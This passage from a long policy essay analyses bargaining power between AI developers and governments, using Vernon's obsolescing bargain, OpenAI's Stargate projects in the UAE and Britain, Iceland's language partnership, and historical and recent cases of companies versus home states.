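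### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

The best-known theory of how this kind of power shifts over time comes from Raymond Vernon's *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), which he wrote with mines and oil fields in mind. Before a foreign company digs, it can choose among several countries, and it has capital and skills that the host lacks, so the host offers it generous terms. But once the company has built a mine, it cannot move it. Local engineers learn the trade, and politicians notice how large the profits are. The host begins to ask, in Vernon's words, "What have you done for me lately?" (quoted in Eden 2000, *The realist adjusts the sails*). The government then raises taxes, demands a share or takes over the whole business. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain because the original terms go out of date.

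The nationalisations in Iran and Libya fit this pattern well, but companies can defend themselves. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) compares two American copper companies whose mines Chile nationalised in 1971. Kennecott had built alliances inside Chile and abroad, and it recovered nearly the full value of its investment. Anaconda had no Chilean allies, and the government took its mines without compensation. In Canada, foreign oil companies defeated a national energy programme by winning the US government's support, moving their rigs out of the country and cancelling new investment.

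The theory holds up much less well outside mining and oil. In *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, Kobrin (1987) studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries and measured bargaining outcomes by the share of each subsidiary that the parent company owned. Bargaining power helped explain the outcomes, but it did not shift steadily to the host governments. The companies' power could even grow where the technology kept changing and the factories belonged to an international network. A government that seizes such a factory still has to get new designs from abroad. Kobrin notes that even oil companies regained some power when production moved into deep water and became technically harder.

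By this reasoning an AI developer should keep its power for a long time, since it replaces its models within months.

### A $10 billion example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a project that will then earn $20 billion over its life, after running costs. The company and the host government have to divide the $20 billion. A simple prediction, based on the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining, is that each side gets its fallback (what it would have without a deal) plus half of whatever is left over. If *V* is the total, *C* the company's fallback and *H* the host's, then

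company's share = *C* + ½ (*V* − *C* − *H*).

Before it builds, the company could invest the same $10 billion in another country and get back $14 billion. The host could get $4 billion from a rival investor. Their project returns $20 billion, which is $2 billion more than these alternatives combined. They split that $2 billion equally, so the company gets $15 billion and the host gets $5 billion. The company's profit is $5 billion after subtracting its investment.

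Now suppose the project is a mine that the company has finished building. The company can sell its trucks for $1 billion if it leaves, and the host can earn $18 billion if it takes over and hires contractors. The company's share falls to $1.5 billion. It has lost $8.5 billion on the whole venture, but it stays because it would get only $1 billion by leaving.

Suppose instead that the project is a data centre, which earns most of its money by running the developer's models. If the host seizes it, the developer stops supplying models and helps block new chips. The host can earn $3 billion by renting out the seized chips until they are too old to be worth running. The developer can earn $9 billion by serving many of the same customers from other countries. Splitting the remaining $8 billion equally gives the developer $13 billion in total and the host $7 billion.

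| Billions of dollars (invented) | Company's fallback | Host's fallback | Company's share | Host's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before building | 14 | 4 | 15 | 5 |
| Mine, after building | 1 | 18 | 1.5 | 18.5 |
| Data centre, after building | 9 | 3 | 13 | 7 |

The host's position improves once the data centre is built, but by $2 billion rather than $13.5 billion, and the developer still makes a profit. Seizing the site would leave the host with $3 billion, less than it had under the original contract.

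The split would change if either side's fallback changed. If the host could buy chips from China and run an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) that was nearly as good, it might earn $10 billion on its own. The developer's share would fall to $9.5 billion, which is less than it spent. If computing power were so scarce worldwide that the developer could earn only $3 billion elsewhere, the two would split the money evenly. A host therefore gains more from having good substitutes, or from being hard to replace, than from having the building on its soil.

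The assumption about ageing chips is realistic. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, modelled the finances of AI data centres in ten countries and found that chips and other computing equipment make up the large majority of the construction cost. Operators replace this equipment every three to six years, so a government that seized a data centre would soon need the data centre's suppliers again.

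The example overstates the host's bargaining power in one respect, though. It assumes that the developer pays for construction, but in OpenAI's two best-known foreign projects a local company does the building.

### What OpenAI offers to countries

OpenAI announced Stargate, its plan for very large data centres in the United States, in January 2025. In May it launched OpenAI for Countries, which extends the plan abroad. OpenAI (2025) offered to help partner states build data centres at home, to adapt ChatGPT to their languages and cultures, to keep improving security, and to set up national start-up funds with both local money and its own. In return, the partners would invest in expanding Stargate, and therefore in "continued US-led AI leadership". The company wanted ten projects in the first phase and said it would coordinate them with the US government.

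The return payment is unusual compared with the oil industry, where the foreign company normally paid the host. Here the host pays for part of its own project and helps finance the foreign company's wider network.

### Stargate UAE

The United Arab Emirates was the first partner. In May 2025 Trump and the Emirati president attended the unveiling of a planned 5-gigawatt (GW) AI campus in Abu Dhabi. It would be the largest outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). A week later OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a cluster on that campus with a capacity of 1 GW, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. At full capacity the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

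Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE G42 and OpenAI plan 1 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi* reports that the Emirati firm G42 builds the cluster, OpenAI and the American software company Oracle operate it, Nvidia supplies the chips, Cisco provides the network, and the Japanese investor SoftBank backs the project. By working with G42, OpenAI is in effect dealing with the Emirati state. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*.

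Stargate UAE also depends on the American government, because it builds on an agreement between the two countries, the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, and needs American permission to import chips. UAE Preferred's promotional page *Stargate UAE on track for 2026 launch* credits the approval of exports to G42 with speeding up construction. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI thanks Trump for "making it possible" and adds that the UAE will invest in Stargate sites in the United States.

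Construction of Stargate UAE has progressed, though slightly behind schedule. In December 2025, the plan was to complete the first 200 megawatts in the third quarter of 2026 (Kamel, 2025, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*). In December 2026, G42's data-centre company, Khazna, announced that it had finished the two buildings for this phase and was starting to test their equipment before regular use (Telecompaper, *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*). The buildings account for a fifth of Stargate UAE's planned capacity and 4% of the wider UAE-US AI campus's.

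Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states in March 2026 and damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE. A month later, its armed forces published a video that named Stargate as a target. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, cites a Reuters report that planners now want to build the rest of Stargate as many smaller sites across the country, some of them underground and with air defences. Reuters relied on unnamed sources and could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan.

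In Vernon's terms, the UAE has paid for much of the fixed investment itself. If Washington stopped the chip exports or OpenAI withdrew its models, G42 would still have the buildings but much less to run in them, so the UAE would gain nothing by seizing assets.

But the UAE has a different source of power in OpenAI's need for more money. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that funds in the region were discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. The UAE also builds quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre there typically takes 22 months from approval to running chips, the shortest time among the ten countries they compared, though the estimate does not account for the war. Each side has a continuing reason to treat the other well, because OpenAI will want money and electricity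 again next year and the UAE will want models and chips.

### Stargate UK

OpenAI announced Stargate UK in September 2025, during Trump's state visit to Britain, with Nvidia and Nscale, a British data-centre company that was to provide the sites. In *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025), OpenAI promised only to "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 advanced chips in the first quarter of 2026, and said it might later go up to 31,000. Offtake means buying what another company's facility produces, so OpenAI was considering whether to rent computing power from Nscale. For comparison, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was already running about 100,000 chips by December 2025.

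On 9 April 2026 OpenAI paused its Stargate UK data center project. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026), the company still saw "huge potential" in Britain and would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) explains that the regulatory complaint was about copyright law, which determines whether developers may train models on protected works without permission.

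The complaint about energy prices is believable. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that doubling the price of electricity would cost a 100 MW American data centre about $441 million over its life, and that a year's delay would cost about $550 million. British projects typically take ten months longer than American ones, which would cost roughly $460 million at the same rate. British industry has recently paid several times the American price for electricity. If the price were three times as high and the cost rose in proportion, the extra electricity cost would be about $880 million, nearly twice the cost of the delay.

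Yet these conditions were already known in September 2025, and OpenAI had other reasons to pull back. Bloomberg reports that it was cutting its spending plans before going public. According to Semafor's *OpenAI pauses UK Stargate project*, it had also decided not to expand the main Stargate site in Texas, where British electricity prices and copyright law don't apply. This suggests that OpenAI would have made cuts anyway and that Britain was an easy place to make them.

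*The Guardian* later raised doubts about how serious the plan had been. According to its reporting, summarised in *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI had apparently not visited a key site before the announcement, and an earlier investigation had found a scaffolding yard and no evidence of construction where a supercomputer was supposed to stand. OpenAI might answer that inspecting sites was Nscale's job.

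The pause embarrassed the British government, which had made AI infrastructure central to its plans for growth. One opposition lawmaker called it a "wake-up call", Semafor reports. Ministers could have tried to win OpenAI back with cheaper power or a more permissive copyright law, as its statement suggested. It is hard to know whether OpenAI meant the statement as pressure, but it came during a political dispute over copyright in Britain and did put pressure on ministers.

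In Vernon's theory, a foreign investor's bargaining power starts to fade once it builds. OpenAI never built anything in Britain, so it never reached that point. Other companies get the same advantage by renting. Ingham (2026) reports in *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* that Microsoft has ended its involvement in Nscale's planned data centre at Loughton in Essex, which will not get power from the grid until the 2030s.

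### Iceland's language partnership

Britain has some bargaining power because OpenAI would not want to lose its market. OpenAI counts Britain among its top five markets for paying subscribers and for developers who build on its models. Iceland has fewer than 400,000 people, and no company would change its plans for fear of losing access to its market.

Iceland approached OpenAI because it worried that if AI systems handled Icelandic badly, people might stop using the language for a large part of daily life. Young Icelanders spend much of their time with software that works best in English. Iceland's president, Guðni Th. Jóhannesson, visited OpenAI in San Francisco with a delegation in 2022, and when the company released GPT-4 in March 2023, it presented Iceland as a partner. About forty volunteers, working with the Icelandic language-technology company Miðeind, wrote and corrected answers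 in Icelandic, and OpenAI used their judgements to train the model. Iceland gained attention for a language that a company looking only at revenue would have left until last, while OpenAI gained expert work and an appealing story for its product launch.

But Iceland gave up its main asset when it gave OpenAI the volunteers' corrections, which it cannot take back out of a trained model. It had already published much of its other language data for anyone to use. This reverses Vernon's bargain, because the host makes the investment that it cannot recover. OpenAI could let the quality of its Icelandic slip in a later model, and Iceland could do little except complain. However, open data also lets OpenAI's rivals train their models in Icelandic, which may protect the language better than an exclusive deal would have.

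A small state can improve its position by dealing with several companies. Eden and Molot's *Insiders, outsiders and host country bargains* extends Vernon's theory to cases where new foreign firms arrive and the bargaining involves more than one company. In November 2025, Iceland agreed with Anthropic on a trial that gave teachers access to the company's model, Claude. Small states can also act together. Singapore and Rwanda drew up an AI guide for the Forum of Small States, a group of 108 countries, and a joint purchase by even some of them would interest a developer much more than an order from Iceland alone. Iceland also has cheap renewable electricity, which was not part of the language partnership.

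### The dispute over "sovereign" AI

OpenAI says that governments came to it asking for their own Stargates. Its case for agreeing starts with the fact that almost no country can build a frontier model by itself. A data centre at home at least keeps sensitive data under national law, which matters for hospitals, banks and security agencies, and it brings construction work, skills and new companies. If American firms refuse, some governments will turn to China, whose systems OpenAI expects to help rulers consolidate power. OpenAI wants countries to build on "democratic AI rails" instead, which means, among other things, that people can choose how they use AI and governments cannot use it to amass control. A partner that later quarrels with OpenAI would still have the power lines, buildings and trained staff, and could look for another supplier. On this view, dependence on an American company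 is a drawback worth accepting, because the realistic alternatives are dependence on a Chinese one or going without.

Critics think the companies are selling sovereignty they do not deliver. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, argue that "sovereign" clouds, models and data centres let private suppliers decide what sovereignty means. A supplier can easily offer to store data inside the country's borders, but it is much less likely to let the country exclude outsiders from decisions, which is an older and more demanding meaning of the word. They compare the deals to Western oil companies' concessions in the Middle East, which brought the hosts money and modern industry but left foreigners in control. They admit that the comparison is imperfect, because the oil companies came to take a resource away and AI companies say they are bringing one. But they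 reply that AI companies may be extracting something too, such as data.

If anything, the oil comparison overstates host governments' bargaining power in AI deals. Iran could nationalise its oil because the oil was in Iran, but a country that rents a model has nothing comparable to take over.

The first partnership is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's talk of democracy. The UAE is a monarchy without a freely elected government, and the man who controls G42 also oversees national security. OpenAI can argue that American partners and American export rules will restrain how the UAE uses the technology, but it named no mechanism for this in its announcement. Some American critics object on security grounds instead. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that such projects could place important strategic assets in a volatile region,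 and the Iranian attacks have strengthened that objection.

OpenAI is probably right that most countries cannot have a frontier model of their own, but some deals with OpenAI may still be bad for them. Yew and colleagues recommend measuring how much technology a supplier actually transfers and tracing where a country's data goes. For the UAE, one could start by asking how much of Stargate's first 200 MW could keep running under Emirati engineers if OpenAI and Oracle left, and with which models.

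## Independent actor or instrument of the home state

The UAE can bargain with OpenAI over money and electricity, but the US government can later change the result by blocking chip exports. Every foreign government that deals with an American developer runs this risk, so it needs to know how far the company decides for itself and how far it acts for its home state, the state whose law governs its headquarters. Political scientists have offered three broad answers, which differ most clearly over what happens when the two disagree.

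### Three accounts of corporate power

Ian Bremmer, head of the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, argued in "The Technopolar Moment", a 2021 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, that the largest technology companies were becoming powers in their own right. World Politics Review's *Big Tech Won’t Run the World* quotes his claim that companies such as Amazon, Meta and Alibaba rival states "for geopolitical influence". According to GZERO Media's *The next great game*, he reasons that these companies build the digital world as well as trade in it. They write the algorithms and the terms and conditions that determine who may take part and what happens there.

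Bremmer distinguished "globalists", which want customers everywhere, from national champions, which side with their own government, and "techno-utopians", whose founders expect technology to outgrow the state. He did not expect every company to defy governments, and he left open whether companies or states would prevail. According to GZERO Media, one of his three possible futures was a technology cold war in which states reassert control. But his thesis is distinctive only if at least some companies can refuse an order from their home government and go unpunished.

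Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman reached almost the opposite conclusion in "Weaponized Interdependence", a 2019 article in *International Security*. Networks for payments or data tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining where the others already are. Every hub sits on some state's territory, and that state can give it orders. The state can demand to see what passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut an opponent off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. One of their main examples is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between the world's banks. The US Treasury demanded SWIFT's records after the attacks of September 2001. In 2012 the EU, under American pressure, made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks, although SWIFT's managers had long presented it as politically neutral.

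Farrell and Newman argue that a state can do this only if it has laws and agencies that let it command the hub, and that users who fear a cut-off will look for another route. But a state that has this power also has a reason to leave its companies large and lightly regulated. In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) likewise concludes that governments gain more by relying on powerful AI companies than by constraining them.

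Swati Srivastava, also a political scientist, doubts that one can separate the two sides so neatly. Her *Hybrid Sovereignty in World Politics* (2022) contrasts an ideal of sovereignty, in which all public authority belongs to the state, with how states actually govern, which often mixes public and private authority. The mixture may rest on a contract, as when the United States hired armed guards from Blackwater in Iraq, or on a private body's recognised place in making rules, as with the International Chamber of Commerce in world trade. It may also be informal and hidden from the public. If she is right, a dispute between a company and its home state should end in a new division of the work, because each controls something that the other needs.

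| Account | What the company does when its home state objects | What would count against the account |
|---|---|---|
| Independent power (Bremmer) | It carries on, and the state adjusts | The company obeys an order that costs it a great deal |
| Instrument (Farrell and Newman) | It obeys, and foreigners bear much of the cost | The company refuses and suffers no serious penalty |
| Hybrid (Srivastava) | It bargains until both sides change position | One side settles the matter alone |

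The last row matters because the hybrid account is otherwise too easy to confirm. Nearly every large company has some government contracts and nearly every government relies on some companies, so finding ties between the two proves little. The account is useful only where neither the company nor the government could have made the decision without the other.

### The East India Company

Elizabeth I gave the English East India Company its charter in 1600, with a monopoly on English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. Charles II added the power to make war and peace with non-Christian rulers in 1661. In 1686 the Company went to war with the Mughal Empire, one of the richest states in the world, and lost. Its envoys had to beg the emperor's pardon and pay a fine. After the Company won victories in Bengal in 1757 and 1764, a later emperor granted it the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and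 two neighbouring provinces, home to tens of millions of people.

In law the Company was an instrument, since its right to fight came from the Crown. But a letter from London took about six months to reach Calcutta, and the Company's officers could start and finish a war before a reply came back. Srivastava's separate article *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (2022) traces how this affected the Company's view of itself, using the records of 16,740 meetings of its managers and shareholders between 1678 and 1795. At first they described their authority as a privilege lent by Crown and Parliament, but as the Company conquered territory, they came to describe it as a right of their own.

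Parliament then took the powers back, but it needed 85 years:

- In 1773, when the Company was close to bankruptcy and needed a loan of £1.4 million, the Regulating Act put a governor-general in Calcutta in charge of decisions on war and treaties, and made the directors show ministers their political correspondence.
- In 1784 Pitt's India Act created a Board of Control, through which ministers could direct the Company's civil and military affairs.
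- In 1813 Parliament ended the monopoly on trade with India and declared that the Crown was sovereign over the Company's territory.
- In 1833 it ended the Company's trade altogether and left it to govern India on the Crown's behalf.
- In 1858, after a rebellion that began among the Company's own soldiers, the Crown took over the government of India.

The Acts took time to work. In the 1784 Act, Parliament called schemes of conquest "repugnant" to the nation and restricted the governor-general's freedom to start wars. Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, still conquered large parts of India.

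The East India Company's history partly supports both the independent and the hybrid account. For more than a century the Crown and the Company needed each other, and the state had no other means of acting in India. In practice, the Company was independent because it was far away and had an army. But Parliament took its powers back without fighting the Company, by changing the terms when the Company needed a loan or a new charter. A modern AI developer has no army and no six-month delay separating it from its home state, so that state can act much faster.

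### ITT and the CIA in Chile

The American conglomerate International Telephone and Telegraph (ITT) owned 70% of Chile's telephone company when Salvador Allende, a socialist, ran for president in 1970, and it expected him to nationalise the company. A US Senate subcommittee on multinational corporations, chaired by Frank Church, later investigated ITT's reaction and published its findings in *The International Telephone and Telegraph Company and Chile, 1970–71* (1973).

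In July 1970 ITT's chief executive, Harold Geneen, met William Broe, who ran the CIA's secret operations in Latin America. Geneen offered to raise a fund for Allende's conservative opponent, Jorge Alessandri, if the CIA would deliver the money. Broe declined. On 4 September Allende came first in the presidential election with less than 37% of the vote, which left the choice to the Chilean Congress. Geneen then offered up to $1 million for a plan to stop Congress from confirming him. John McCone, an ITT director who had once run the CIA, took the offer to Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, and to the CIA's director.

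The government did not take the money. Later that month Broe proposed that American banks delay credit to Chile and that companies delay deliveries and spare parts until its economy suffered. ITT's managers thought this would not work and turned it down. Each side had tried to use the other and been refused. The subcommittee concluded that ITT had "overstepped the line of acceptable corporate behavior" by trying to draw the CIA into manipulating the election.

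A second Senate inquiry led by Church reported in *Covert Action in Chile* (1975) that ITT and the CIA had cooperated more than this suggests. ITT had put about $350,000 into Alessandri's campaign, and the CIA had advised it on how to pass the money secretly, which makes the arrangement an example of Srivastava's hidden kind of hybrid. But President Richard Nixon had his own reasons to fear a socialist government in Chile, and in September he ordered the CIA to keep Allende out of office, so the cooperation does not show that ITT was steering American policy.

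ITT gained little from it. Chile took control of the telephone company in 1971. When the columnist Jack Anderson published ITT's internal memos in March 1972, Allende broke off talks about compensation. The US agency that had insured the investment then refused to pay until arbitrators overruled it in 1974.

The episode illustrates a danger to host governments that is not central to Bremmer's account or to Farrell and Newman's. A company too weak to coerce a foreign state and too independent to take orders from its home state can still try to enlist its home state in a private quarrel.

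### The order to Anthropic

In June 2026 Anthropic, a frontier developer, disagreed openly with its home state. It had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to some partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets chosen organisations use Mythos to find and fix software flaws. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak), and the government learned of it.

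On 12 June the Commerce Department placed both models under export controls, which a home state uses to decide which foreigners may receive a technology. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours of the order.

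*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' accounts, which disagree on nearly all the important facts. David Sacks, the former White House chief adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had turned up a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. It later reported that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report.

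Some critics saw the order as revenge, since the company was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it, and at first the government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar abilities. But two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, which makes it less likely that revenge was the only motive. Even the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which is very critical of the administration, acknowledges that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

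The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Rozenshtein writes that export controls had never restricted access to an AI model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order relied on two powers, one over emerging technologies essential to national security and one over items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Neither power clearly covers a Canadian programmer using a chatbot. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it had none.

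Anthropic complied the same evening, even though it had objected publicly, had a plausible legal argument and sold a product with, by its own count, hundreds of millions of users. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of an independent power. A customer, the legal-technology start-up Legion, went to court instead, suing on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access, SC Magazine UK reports.

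The dispute's outcome looks more like a hybrid. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Tech Policy Press quotes his finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place". On 30 June the department lifted the controls altogether, and both models returned the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also led to more refusals of harmless requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

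The government could not have built that filter. It also needed technical help to judge how serious the jailbreak was, and the first evidence had come from another company. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are now drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. If governments use it to decide when to act, private companies will have written part of the standard for government intervention. But the government had much more bargaining power. Anthropic made its promises around the time its best products were off the market, and only the government could decide when they came back.

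### What foreign governments lost

Before the order, Anthropic had given Mythos to organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in health care, power and water supply, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post (2026). It had also offered the EU access after weeks of negotiation. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the EU lost this access within days. Foreigners could still use Anthropic's older models, and the interruption lasted less than three weeks, but it did lasting damage to their confidence that a signed agreement with the company would hold.

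Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, told Osmonbekov (2026, *‘Making China the elephant in the room’*) that the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset". He thought the order opened an era in which Washington would use American AI as a weapon against its allies. "Weapon" is probably too strong a word for what happened in June, because Washington made no public demand of Europe in return for access, and the order cut off Americans too. A government seeking a concession would have chosen its targets more carefully. Still, the order showed allies that Washington could cut them off, and a later administration could do so on purpose.

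Delegates in Évian discussed the "trusted partners" scheme as a way round the problem. Reuters' sources said that national representatives raised it mainly with Lutnick, at the opening dinner on 15 June. Stargardter reported that on 17 June Macron predicted progress within weeks. He was partly right, but the list of 26 June contained only American organisations. Fable 5 became available worldwide on 1 July because the Commerce Department had lifted its order, and there was still no international scheme. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government on when its foreign Glasswing partners would get Mythos 5.

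The phrase "trusted partner" then became part of a domestic system whose rules are secret. The executive order of 2 June had already planned for the government to see powerful new models before any other partner, above a threshold that is classified, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out. The order also stated that it created no mandatory licence. In August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the order called for, but did not publish it. By September companies badly wanted to become trusted partners, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described the programme as confusing. In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) writes that it is unresolved whether the framework allows developers to share models with foreign governments.

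This secrecy makes it hard to interpret what companies do. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute, although American organisations had tested it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relies on the *Financial Times*, reports that this had never happened before with an Anthropic model and that British officials feared American companies were becoming more protectionist. Nobody has confirmed the reason. Washington may have discouraged the company, or Anthropic may have anticipated an objection that never came or been in a hurry. A general ban seems unlikely, because OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier, but Britain still cannot tell whether to complain to Anthropic or to the US government.

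This may hurt American companies too, as Macron argued publicly. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) sums up the message to foreign buyers as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI." An industry source in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) expressed the same worry about overseas sales. This reaction would follow from Farrell and Newman's theory, since every time a state uses a chokepoint, it gives others a reason to build a way around it, though few countries could do so soon.

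### Jensen Huang in Beijing

In May 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, travelled with Trump to Beijing to meet Xi Jinping. He was a late addition and joined the trip in Alaska, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed*. The two presidents talked briefly about AI safety, but the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said they did not discuss controls on chips.

Huang had long argued that such controls deprive American companies of a huge market and push China to develop its own chips faster. He got much of what he wanted in December 2025, when Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a powerful chip though not the company's best, and that the US government would take 25% of the revenue. The Commerce Department reportedly then licensed sales to some Chinese firms. But CSIS notes that as of May, no H200 had reportedly reached China, because the Chinese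 authorities restricted purchases.

None of the three accounts quite covers this outcome. Nvidia wanted to sell, and its home state had agreed and would take a share of the proceeds, which made the two almost business partners. Both failed because the Chinese government refused. A chokepoint gives a state power only over buyers who still need the product, so China had good reason to refuse if it believed, as Huang does, that Chinese firms will develop better chips of their own when they cannot rely on Nvidia's.

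Farrell and Newman have adjusted their argument in this direction. In *The twilight of tech unilateralism* (2025), Farrell writes that the United States now has to live in a world where other powers also control chokepoints. His example, taken from the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, is China's hold on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. When two states can hurt each other in this way, both the home state and the host state may limit what an American company can do, and travelling with the president does not help the company much.

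### Starlink in Ukraine

The strongest case for independence comes from SpaceX, Elon Musk's satellite company. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and attacked its communications, SpaceX switched on its satellite internet service, Starlink, within days. Bremmer (2025) writes in *The Technopolar Paradox* that SpaceX sent thousands of terminals and provided the service at no cost. The US government's aid agency, however, bought some of the early terminals. Ukraine's army soon relied on Starlink to direct artillery and fly drones.

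In September 2022 Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with unmanned boats guided by Starlink. SpaceX had not enabled the service there, and Musk refused Ukrainian officials' request to turn it on. He later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk at first said that Musk had switched off existing coverage, but Isaacson corrected this. In July 2025 Reuters reported a more serious intervention. According to its sources, Musk had ordered engineers to cut coverage in areas that Ukraine was trying to retake in the autumn of 2022, including parts of the Kherson region, and Ukrainian troops lost contact with one another. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not say what was wrong with it.

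A private citizen therefore decided whether an attack in a foreign war could go ahead. No embassy or parliament took part, and Ukraine had no way to appeal. The case strongly supports Bremmer's argument.

When Musk did not switch on SpaceX's service in Crimea, he acted independently of Ukraine but not of the United States. No public evidence shows that he disobeyed an American government order to provide it. Musk said in 2023 that American sanctions prevented him from offering service there without official approval, and that he would have switched it on if the president had told him to. It is uncertain how much the sanctions influenced him at the time, but the American government had left the decision to SpaceX, so the case cannot show that a company can defy its home state.

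SpaceX soon asked the Pentagon to take over the cost of Starlink in Ukraine, and in June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had a contract for the service but kept the details secret. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting Ukraine off from Starlink while pressing it for a minerals deal. Musk denied the report. If it is right, a service that had shown a company's independence three years earlier had become the kind of chokepoint that Farrell and Newman describe. Bremmer himself also moves away from pure corporate independence in his 2025 essay, whose subtitle refers to a "frightening fusion" of technological and state power.

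### Who decides what

When the US government orders a frontier developer to stop supplying a model, the developer stops. Farrell and Newman's account fits these decisions well, and it would probably hold for any large American developer, because American law reaches the staff, the investors and most of the computers. A developer could in principle move abroad, but it would lose years and still need chips that Washington controls.

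The government's dependence on the companies does limit how far it can push them, and makes it harder to punish one for a few years than for a few weeks. Chatham House notes reports that Anthropic's engineers were helping the National Security Agency use Mythos against foreign targets while the Pentagon was treating the company as a security risk.

Where the home state has given no order, the company decides, and Bremmer's account is the better guide. The company chooses, for example, which countries get a data centre or a language project, what the service costs, whom an executive visits, and what it says in public. Chatham House reports that Anthropic repeated its call for a global pause in AI development, which the administration rejects, in the same month that it obeyed the export order. But companies have this freedom only while the government takes no interest, and a foreign partner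 cannot know how long that will last. Before June 2026, for instance, few people would have expected a customer's nationality to matter.

Srivastava's account works best for judgements that require both legal authority and technical knowledge, such as whether a safeguard is good enough or who can be trusted with a dangerous model. Officials can forbid a release, but they depend heavily on developers for technical knowledge of the model.

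A foreign government should choose its negotiating partner accordingly. A paper from the University of Surrey advises mid-sized countries to negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts, which is sound advice for restricted models. A written American commitment would at least give France someone to hold responsible if Washington cut off Mythos again. Iceland, which wants a model that handles Icelandic well, can keep dealing directly with OpenAI. If Britain wants to test dangerous models before their release, it needs an agreement with both the developer, which has the model, and Washington, which can forbid the developer to share it.

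## Regulatory capture

A government that needs technical help from the companies it regulates, as Washington did in its dispute with Anthropic, can easily end up with rules that suit those companies. The problem becomes regulatory capture when an industry, through its own actions, steadily shifts the rules away from the public interest and towards its own. People often accuse AI companies of this, but proving it is much harder.

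### From Stigler to Carpenter and Moss

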